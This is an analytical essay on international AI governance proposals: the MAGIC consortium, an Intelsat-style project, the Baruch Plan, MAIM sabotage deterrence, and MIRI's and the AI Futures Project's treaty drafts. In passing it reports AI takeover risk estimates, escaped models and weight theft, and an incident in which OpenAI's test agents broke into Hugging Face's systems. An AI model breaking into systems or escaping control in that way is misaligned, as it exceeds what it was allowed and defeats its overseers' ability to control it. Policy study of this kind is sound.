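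Part of this objection no longer applies if the government sets the limits, because companies don't need an exemption to obey a law. The worry about barriers to entry remains. A new company with no customers could not use 70% of its compute to serve them, so it would have to leave most of its chips idle while OpenAI earned revenue under the same rule. Audits also cost a small company proportionately more.

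Amodei's June proposal would apply only to models above a threshold of compute, which would spare most start-ups. But as algorithms improve, a company below the threshold could build a dangerous model, and regulators would then have to lower the threshold and burden more small firms. A few years of slower progress may justify some protection for incumbents, as long as the rules do not let the protected companies choose the pace. That argument will be harder to make abroad, because a rule that shields OpenAI and Anthropic from American start-ups would also shield them from Chinese companies if it became international.

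## Would a single international developer end the race?

An international regulator would have less to do if there were only one developer. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, proposed a single developer in an April 2023 Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. On his "Island", experts would build the most powerful AI in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. All other attempts to build such AI would be illegal. A system could leave the Island only once it was provably safe.

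Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described a similar project in more detail. Only their consortium would be allowed to train AI above a compute threshold, for which they suggested 10²⁴ operations. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs and would check each other's enforcement. They would also deny advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

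The consortium's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose limits they could prove. They would make the models more capable only if they found such designs, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The computers would not be connected to the internet, and the site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would face background checks, prison for leaking secrets, and a ban on similar work after they left.

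The plan is much less specific about who would be in charge. Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rule, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes the consortium, expects world leaders and AI experts to determine when further development is safe. If they disagreed, it would matter a great deal who prevailed.

### A project modelled on Intelsat

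The research group Forethought prefers Intelsat, a precedent from the space race. This international organisation owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, the United States could have built the system alone but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. In 1964, the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

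The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5%, so it needed the support of at least some Europeans. In return for so much early control, it promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped its share at 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively adapts this to AI and includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the consortium's threshold. The project would own its models, hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build them, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten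 times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI at first, in the hope that a project with a long lead could slow down at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken.

Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that verifiably stay below the training threshold and do not attack members. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and how to enforce the rules, would need a two-thirds majority.

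With 52% of the votes, the United States could block any attempt to enforce the rules against itself, and it might be able to make major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share would be at least 52/77, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. The proposal's summary guards against this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

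| | The consortium (MAGIC) | Intelsat for AGI | The Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country, with the US and China as possible leaders | Nine founders; other countries and very large companies can buy in | States and private firms |
| Voting | No rule set | By equity, with 52% for the US | No rule set |
| Models | Stay in the secure site unless shown to be safe | Belong to the project | Bought or built, then shared |
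| Outsiders | Lose access to advanced chips | Get a share of profits and access to models if they stop frontier training; otherwise lose all AI-related trade | Can build their own frontier AI |

The Collaborative has no monopoly, so it could share AI widely and still leave the United States and China racing. A "CERN for AI" would have the same limitation unless governments also shut down its competitors. CERN's physicists have little competition because almost nobody else can afford such a machine, whereas several companies already own the equipment for frontier AI. Belfield, whose own plan includes a US-led partnership of allies, cites a 2024 report that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had signaled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI". The partnership of "AI bridge powers" in the Oxford Martin blueprint would also just add another developer.

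### What would a monopoly solve?

A monopoly helps most with the problem of private developers. Companies would work for the project as contractors or build only smaller models. An auditor would no longer have to judge whether a company's large training run was for safety research, because every large run outside the project would be illegal. Governments would still have to write the ban into their own laws. Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that the threshold must fall as algorithms improve. The project's contractor might understand the models much better than the officials supervising it.

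A single international developer would end the race between its members, but the race could continue with any capable country that stayed out. Under Forethought's plan, China could receive equity without joining. The plan sets aside 10% for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population, so China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive roughly 1%. It could buy more by becoming a member. But as an outsider, it would give up developing frontier AI in return for about a fiftieth of the American share, restricted access to models, and some promises.

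Hausenloy and colleagues hope the United States and China will jointly champion their consortium. That would end the race between them, but handing frontier research to a shared project would limit each government more than any ceiling on its own training runs. The two governments would therefore first have to settle the same disputes over shares, checks and penalties that make a ceiling hard to negotiate.

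With a single developer, investigators would have fewer suspects in an emergency. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had broken into its systems, but an escaped model of exceptional ability would probably come from the project or from someone breaking the ban. Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, so they would not have to persuade a company to act. But smaller, legal models could still cause a crisis, and neither plan sets out how the project would warn an excluded rival.

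With a single international developer, the commitment problem would arise among the project's members. If two rival states jointly own the only developer, neither need fear that the other will build superintelligence first, but each must trust whoever controls the site and the model weights (the parameters that make up a trained model). The host government could send in soldiers to seize the site, and a member with many citizens on the staff could have them copy the weights. A neutral host such as Singapore would be less tempted to seize the project, but it could not defend the site against a superpower.

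Forethought proposes several protections against an American takeover. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. The weights would be encrypted and split among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures and the shutdown switches would give the allies something to withhold from the United States if it broke the agreement.

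Forethought is unsure whether splitting the weights is technically feasible. Even if it is, a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the computers it runs on may then be able to copy it. If the contractor is American, its engineers will also know how to train another model. To do so, the United States would need only enough chips of its own, and half the project's data centres would already be on its soil.

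The draft treaty is also interim, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members could postpone the hard questions because everyone expected American dominance to decline. The 2025 report acknowledges that with AI, that dominance might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to give up influence later. The allies might therefore renegotiate when they had the least bargaining power. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

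### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international monopoly on the technology behind them. The idea came from a group of advisers whose leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, and recommended an Atomic Development Authority, which Ho and colleagues later took as one model for the Collaborative. The Authority would own the world's uranium and carry out all work that could lead to a bomb, while countries could run nuclear power stations under licence. Its plants would be spread among countries so that no state would be dangerously far ahead if the Authority collapsed.

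The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for swift punishment of violators and said that no great power should be able to veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate system of control was working.

Baruch argued that a monopoly would make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would be breaking the rules. This argument is weaker for AI, because large data centres would still have lawful uses, and they look the same from outside whatever their chips are doing.

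Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they would wait until after that to consider how to make sure everyone complied. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

Each order favoured the country that proposed it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch's process would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States could then have abandoned the plan, keeping its bombs and what it had learned about Soviet capabilities. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb.

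The veto took up much of the argument, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably worthless. If a great power had broken the treaty, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, and other states could have made that threat whatever the Security Council decided. For the same reason, the American veto over enforcement in Forethought's plan may matter less than it seems. The allies' power over the United States would depend more on their chip machinery and shutdown switches than on their votes.

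At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had no chance of adoption because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected the US monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

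Even a successful agreement would have run into difficulty within a decade. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that the plan relied on uranium being rare, and that prospectors had found much more of it by the 1950s. Better algorithms could similarly weaken a monopoly based on compute.

ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. The blogger Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, and countries did create the weaker IAEA. But this is one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against treating its outcome as the main evidence. Some conditions were better in 1946 than they are for AI, because the world had just seen two cities destroyed and governments owned the technology. Others were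 worse, because the great powers knew less about each other and had more sharply opposed interests than in 2021, when Zaidi and Dafoe were writing.

The closest parallel between the Baruch Plan and Forethought's AI proposal is the order of steps. Forethought would have China prove that it had stopped training frontier models while an American-led project trained larger ones than ever. China would disarm first, as Baruch in effect asked the Soviet Union to do, and its main assurance would be a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

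### Too much power in one place?

A single developer of superintelligence could become more powerful than any government. If one country led the project, others could at least threaten war or cut off parts for chipmaking until it shared the models. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that this check is weaker when the leading project belongs to a coalition. The coalition would have more military power, might control the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer countries outside to oppose it.

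Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will demand safeguards. The project would also have to design its AI not to be loyal to any single country or person. These protections are worth having, but they protect the members only from each other. People elsewhere would have only a small share of the equity and whatever the members chose to promise them.

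*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people around the world to buy their shares, with stronger corporate governance and government rules. It argues that this is more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close. Foreign shareholders would gain from an American company's success, which might make its lead easier to accept. But dividends would do little to reassure a government that feared military defeat, and several companies could still race each other unless further agreements stopped them.

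If a monopoly chose a poor approach to safety, it would also have no competitor working on a better one. A thief who broke in could take the most dangerous models in the world. Forethought also worries that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence and even an AI takeover. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of up to ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though more sites would be harder to secure. They also propose vetting research before sharing it, even with member states, because a method that made small models safer might make the largest ones more powerful. Member states would then have to accept that the project was keeping some discoveries from them.

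The objection about China is harder to answer. Forethought lists racing or conflict with an excluded China among the drawbacks of its plan. It presumes that the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, so it does not propose this. Instead, it encourages China to join later, and keeps Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The 2025 report suggests a compromise in which a small group has full access to the technology and a larger group has less. China would be in the larger group and could not stop the founders from using what they had built.

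Hausenloy and colleagues avoid this by inviting China from the start, but negotiations would then be slower and the project's secrets harder to keep. Intelsat's founders took only two years to reach an agreement partly because they left out the Soviet Union, which they expected to delay the talks. They could leave it out because satellites for telephone calls and television posed little threat to Moscow. Forethought itself suggests that some countries could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if the United States tried to build AGI alone. China could make the same threats against a coalition.

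## Can the threat of sabotage replace an agreement?

A country outside a joint AI project can threaten the project's data centres without anyone's permission. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats could keep rivals from racing. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state holds back from trying to dominate the world through AI because it expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

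Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a rival built superintelligence and kept control of it, other states would be at the rival's mercy, and if the rival lost control, those states would still be in danger. They therefore expect any capable government to prefer sabotage to waiting. They think the great powers are already in this position, with or without a treaty. They say they are describing a form of deterrence, not calling for attacks.

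They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Meanwhile, states would grow richer from ordinary AI and accept more inspections to avoid sabotage. Eventually, these states might develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreed division of the benefits.

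### What the threat needs

For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to see how far a project has got, roughly agree on what would provoke an attack, and disrupt the project in time. They must also leave a project alone if it stops.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the danger | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Large data centres are easy to see, but what their chips are doing is not |
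| Both sides know where the line lies | A nuclear strike is unmistakable | AI takes over research by degrees |
| The response works in time | Surviving weapons can strike back after an attack | Attackers must act before the project succeeds, and the developer may recover |
| Restraint brings safety | A state can keep its weapons and avoid retaliation by not using them | A state must give up its project and trust the rival to leave it alone |

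A state that stopped its project would want to know that the rival threatening it had stopped too, and this last condition gets the least attention. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself. The result would be mutual restraint, even without a signed agreement.

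Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other in advance how they might escalate, starting with spying, then covert interference, open interference, physical attacks and wider hostilities. They would prepare cyberattacks to reduce the need for missiles, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Inspections would help them distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only a verdict. Rivals could also share off-switches.

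Another proposal is for states to agree not to fortify their data centres. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. As for the other three, they doubt that a victim could still hit back, that a strike would succeed, and that nobody would lose control of the weapon itself.

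Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reject this test because MAIM relies on pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and pre-emption doesn't require weapons that survive a first strike. They add that sabotage can deter even if the victim never finds out who did it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about surviving a first strike, but their point about attribution fits badly with the rest of their case. They also want governments to use small attacks to show growing discomfort and a readiness to go further. An untraceable attack may slow a project, but the victim won't learn from it who objects or what would satisfy them.

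Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first the expected response. During the Cold War, a president with an ambiguous radar warning could wait because American submarines would survive an attack. Under MAIM, a government that suspected a rival of approaching superintelligence might have only a short time in which sabotage could still work.

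### Can rivals see what they are supposed to stop?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to doubt that states can monitor each other's AI projects well enough for threats of sabotage to work. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that it had built comparatively cheaply. Breakthroughs may also come faster than spies can report them. There are many laboratories to watch, with at least a dozen doing frontier work in the United States alone. Finally, spying on a project can look like stealing from it, and the same operation may well do both.

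Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI program could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. They might also miss a new design that puts China ahead. If each side knows that the other could mistake a civilian project for a rush to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first.

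Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility comes from the race itself, so rivals would misread each other even without MAIM. They argue that MAIM at least includes inspections and agreed steps of escalation. They also say that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act.

This answer is fair about false negatives, since no policy helps a government that fails to notice a breakthrough. It is weaker on false alarms. A government that misreads a stockpile of chips can ordinarily spend more on its own AI or ask for talks. If it has promised to disable dangerous projects, the same mistake could start a conflict. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

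### Where would the line be?

A country could move gradually toward a recursion, in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this to an aggressor taking territory in pieces too small to justify a war. Each new model automates a little more research than the last, and no single step seems to justify sabotage. By the time AI does all the research, rivals may have very little time left to respond.

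Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can tolerate some vagueness about what would provoke a response. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Courts also apply words like "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early acts of sabotage to make the line clear if talks fail to do so.

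However, everybody would notice a national blackout, and a court usually judges conduct after it has happened. Under MAIM, a government must judge research that is still going on in secret, before it has done any harm. Using sabotage to communicate the line also takes time. If a recursion needed six months and analysts needed three to recognise it, leaders would have three months to try a mild measure, wait for a response and decide whether to go further.

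MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the threat of sabotage would then hold back advanced AI in general, including much that Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow.

### Would sabotage deter a determined state?

Rehman and colleagues argue that a state might race even if it believed the threat of sabotage. It would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it would lose little by racing.

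How reliable sabotage must be to deter a state depends on how much the state loses if its project is sabotaged. Suppose winning the race is worth V to a state, sabotage would stop its project with probability d, and being stopped would leave it worse off by C than if it had never raced. The state holds back only if dC is greater than (1 − d)V, so d must exceed V/(V + C). If V is 100 and C is 10, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91% of the time. If C is 100, it has to succeed more than 50% of the time. Rehman and colleagues in effect set C close to zero, in which case only near-certain sabotage would deter a state.

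MIRI doubts that sabotage could come near such figures. Developers can repair equipment and restart training from a saved copy, so an attack usually just delays them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on more slowly. MIRI notes that cautious leaders might give up at a lower risk of failure than such a calculation implies, but that fear of a rival's victory could also make leaders reckless.

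The alternative is to raise C by threatening things other than the AI project. This replaces deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, with deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. MIRI considers punishment far more likely than denial to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that could not be deterred. Such a state would have to spend money and time protecting its project. It might choose safer methods if the threats applied mainly to a recursion, and everyone else would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. These effects could give governments more time, which is valuable if they use it to make AI safer or reach an agreement. But states would still be racing, though with more obstacles, and the original claim was that MAIM would prevent a race.

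### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A state that attacks its rival's data centres also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response. Physical attacks would be riskier still. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether a Chinese long-range missile was carrying a nuclear warhead.

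China also has less reason to take such risks if superintelligence would not leave it helpless. Fearon argues that it would not, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear power, thousands of things would have to go right at the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If Fearon is right, China's nuclear weapons could keep it secure even after it lost the race, and they would protect it better than sabotage would.

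In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent could still attack.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal judgements, but on these figures MAIM is far from a default that governments can rely on.

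### How does the argument fare in 2026?

Hendrycks and colleagues reported a correlation of more than 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. They used it to argue that export controls on chips would limit what rogue actors could do. If the correlation held, a rival could also roughly judge AI progress by counting data centres. But faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration METR found at Anthropic, so a foreign government that relied on that count would have missed much of the change.

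The proposed line has also become less clear. METR roughly estimates that AI may already account for most of that acceleration, although it cannot yet replace a company's whole research staff. A rival that waits for research to be fully automated may therefore act only after much of the shift in power has taken place.

Physical targets still matter, since thousands of AIs doing research would need many chips to run on and to test their ideas. But these could be the same chips that serve customers during the day. Moving data centres away from cities would protect city residents, but an attack could still cut off hospitals and businesses that used the service. The targets may also shrink over time. A commenter on Delaney's essay calculates that if efficiency triples every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years.

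MAIM also conflicts with efforts to make AI companies more secure. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model, partly to better protect its parameters. A government that relied on sabotage could see this as the kind of fortification that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid. But weak security would help thieves and terrorists as well as foreign governments trying to keep the peace.

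Some RAND researchers would instead have developers make their systems hard to disable. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep investing and prepare society for disruption. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient American AI industry to deter conflict. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no state has to fear sudden defeat. The acceleration at Anthropic makes that harder to assume, though it came from one company and does not show a matching jump in national power. Resilient data centres would protect reckless projects as well as careful ones, so these strategies could reduce the danger of war but leave the race largely unchanged.

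### Does MAIM replace an institution?

MAIM addresses two of the four problems that strain institutions for AI. It discourages racing by making victory less likely. It also lets a declining state rely on its own ability to interfere rather than on its rival's promise. But a preventive attack becomes more attractive when sabotage is easy, as in the model of shifting power. The protection may also not last, since a state with much better AI would probably have better defences too.

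MAIM offers little help in an emergency beyond a way to disable a dangerous project, and it could make the emergency harder to handle. Engineers whose training run failed would have to consider foreign sabotage along with ordinary faults. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it took days to establish that the attackers were OpenAI's test agents. A government that expected sabotage might have blamed a rival in the meantime. An incident channel between the two governments would therefore be more valuable under MAIM than without it.

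The threat of sabotage can restrain private companies only through their governments. The US government would have to believe a Chinese warning, then find the legal power to stop the developer. MIRI suggests that a government might instead let its companies continue for fear of losing the lead. More than one country could also carry out sabotage. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, since Russia cannot compete in AI, and a settlement between the United States and China would not bind Russia.

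Hendrycks and Khoja write that the simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, but they accept that more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards inspections. MIRI finds this circular because the threat is meant to secure inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry it out. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but MIRI compares that to blackmail.

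The problem is not completely circular, because governments already spy on each other and can start from what they know. Satellite images might be enough to support a demand for access to a particular data centre. But the most important red line depends on whether AI is doing the research inside, and satellite images reveal much less about that.

MAIM could still strengthen an agreement. The Governance Organization would have almost no means of punishing a superpower, whereas a rival able to disable an illegal training run could make cheating less worthwhile. But inspectors who certify that a data centre is following the rules may also learn how to attack it. A state that hoped to become less vulnerable would therefore have strong reason to keep them out, especially if an unfavourable report could prompt an attack, while a state that had accepted its vulnerability would have less to hide.

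## How many of the gaps would a restrictive treaty close?

Under MAIM, rivals have to guess how much AI development would provoke an attack. A treaty could set an explicit limit. In November 2023, Andrea Miotti, one of the people behind the MAGIC consortium, and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty built around a global compute cap, a ban on training AI with more than an agreed amount of compute. The draft also called for emergency response plans, protection for whistleblowers and talks on an agency to enforce the ban.

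Two later proposals develop the idea in far more detail. One would halt frontier development, perhaps for decades, while the other would let it continue under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together.

### A ban on large training runs

MIRI, which also wanted to draw MAIM's red line at concentrations of chips, proposed the halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping, and includes a draft treaty.

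The treaty's executive council would at first have two members, the United States and China. Decisions would need both votes, and either country could veto proposals from the treaty's technical body. The head of that body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

| Compute used in training (operations) | Rule | Where known models fall |
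|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴) |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, on site and in writing | GPT-3 from 2020 (about 3 × 10²³) |
| Less than 10²² | No report or approval needed | GPT-2 from 2019 (on the order of 10²¹) |

The upper limit is the same as the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it. People could keep using these models, many of which are public, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Frontier models are well above the limit. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, a figure one hundred times the treaty's limit.

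To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, owners would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Countries would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

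Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

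Countries that stayed out of the treaty would get no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The threat of sabotage would remain, but as a last resort for enforcing written limits.

### Plan A

The other proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write parts of the scenario, explains the main steps:

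1. The two countries locate all existing chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones and let each other's auditors into their data centres. They pause new training in the meantime.
2. Training resumes at the audited sites, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, and put it to work on alignment.

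Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and other countries could see whether it was doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that companies should publish almost everything about how they train their models. Conversations between customers and AI would stay private, at least in principle.

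According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that auditors could find 98.5% of existing chips. But Hamamoto (2026) points out in *What Is AI 2040?* that in the scenario itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The AI Futures Project calculates that it would take a country more than a decade to turn its hidden chips into a decisive advantage. Its register would be coarser than MIRI's because in the first year it would cover only owners of more than about 2,800 H100s or their equivalent.

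Under Plan A the world keeps building chips, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would start with far more compute than the old one. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States and China to build their new data centres within easy reach of each other, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep running. If one country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres, ideally without killing anyone.

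The people who wrote the Plan A scenario think governments will probably not adopt the plan. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance at between 3% and 15% in a supplement to the scenario. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it", and Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project also estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that estimate and the 3% to 15% range are both right, the chance that governments adopt such a deal and keep it in good order for a decade is about 2% to 8%.

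A plan can be worth recommending even if governments are unlikely to adopt it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, compared with 25% for an all-out race. The 48% is more troubling, because a collapse would be more dangerous the later it came.

### How the treaties do on the four problems

The table assumes that the United States and China have both signed.

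| Problem | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment under shifting power | Partly addressed: a halt slows the shift, but a state that left would still have its chips | Partly addressed: each state could destroy the other's new data centres, if it dared |
| Racing between leading states | Addressed for as long as the limits work | Addressed for as long as the ceiling works |
| Emergencies | Partly addressed: the technical body can pause a training run, but has little control over models already in use | Partly addressed: rivals can watch each other's research and cut off chips, but have no agreed procedure |
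| Private developers | Addressed if national law backs the treaty | Addressed if national law backs the treaty |

Both treaties would do more to close the gaps than any of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues described, mainly because they would limit AI development itself. They are strongest on private developers. Under MIRI's draft, a company could not start even a medium-sized training run until a foreign inspector had approved it. There is precedent for turning such duties into domestic law. In 1998, the United States passed an act to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its companies. Its constitution also lets the government take private property, such as chips, if it pays the owners.

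Friedman thinks Plan A makes this look too easy by giving the United States and China each other's strengths. In the scenario, an alarmed president quickly reorganises the American industry, but in reality private companies own the laboratories, Congress writes the laws and judges hear the owners' complaints. China could direct its companies much faster, but it is badly suited to independent audits and to honest disclosure about military work.

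The treaties would help less in an emergency. If a model escaped, a register of chips would help investigators find the data centre it came from, and under Plan A outsiders might already have noticed something odd in the published research. But MIRI's draft mainly controls training, so people could still test what older models can do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind. Miotti and Wasil's shorter draft at least required governments to prepare emergency plans.

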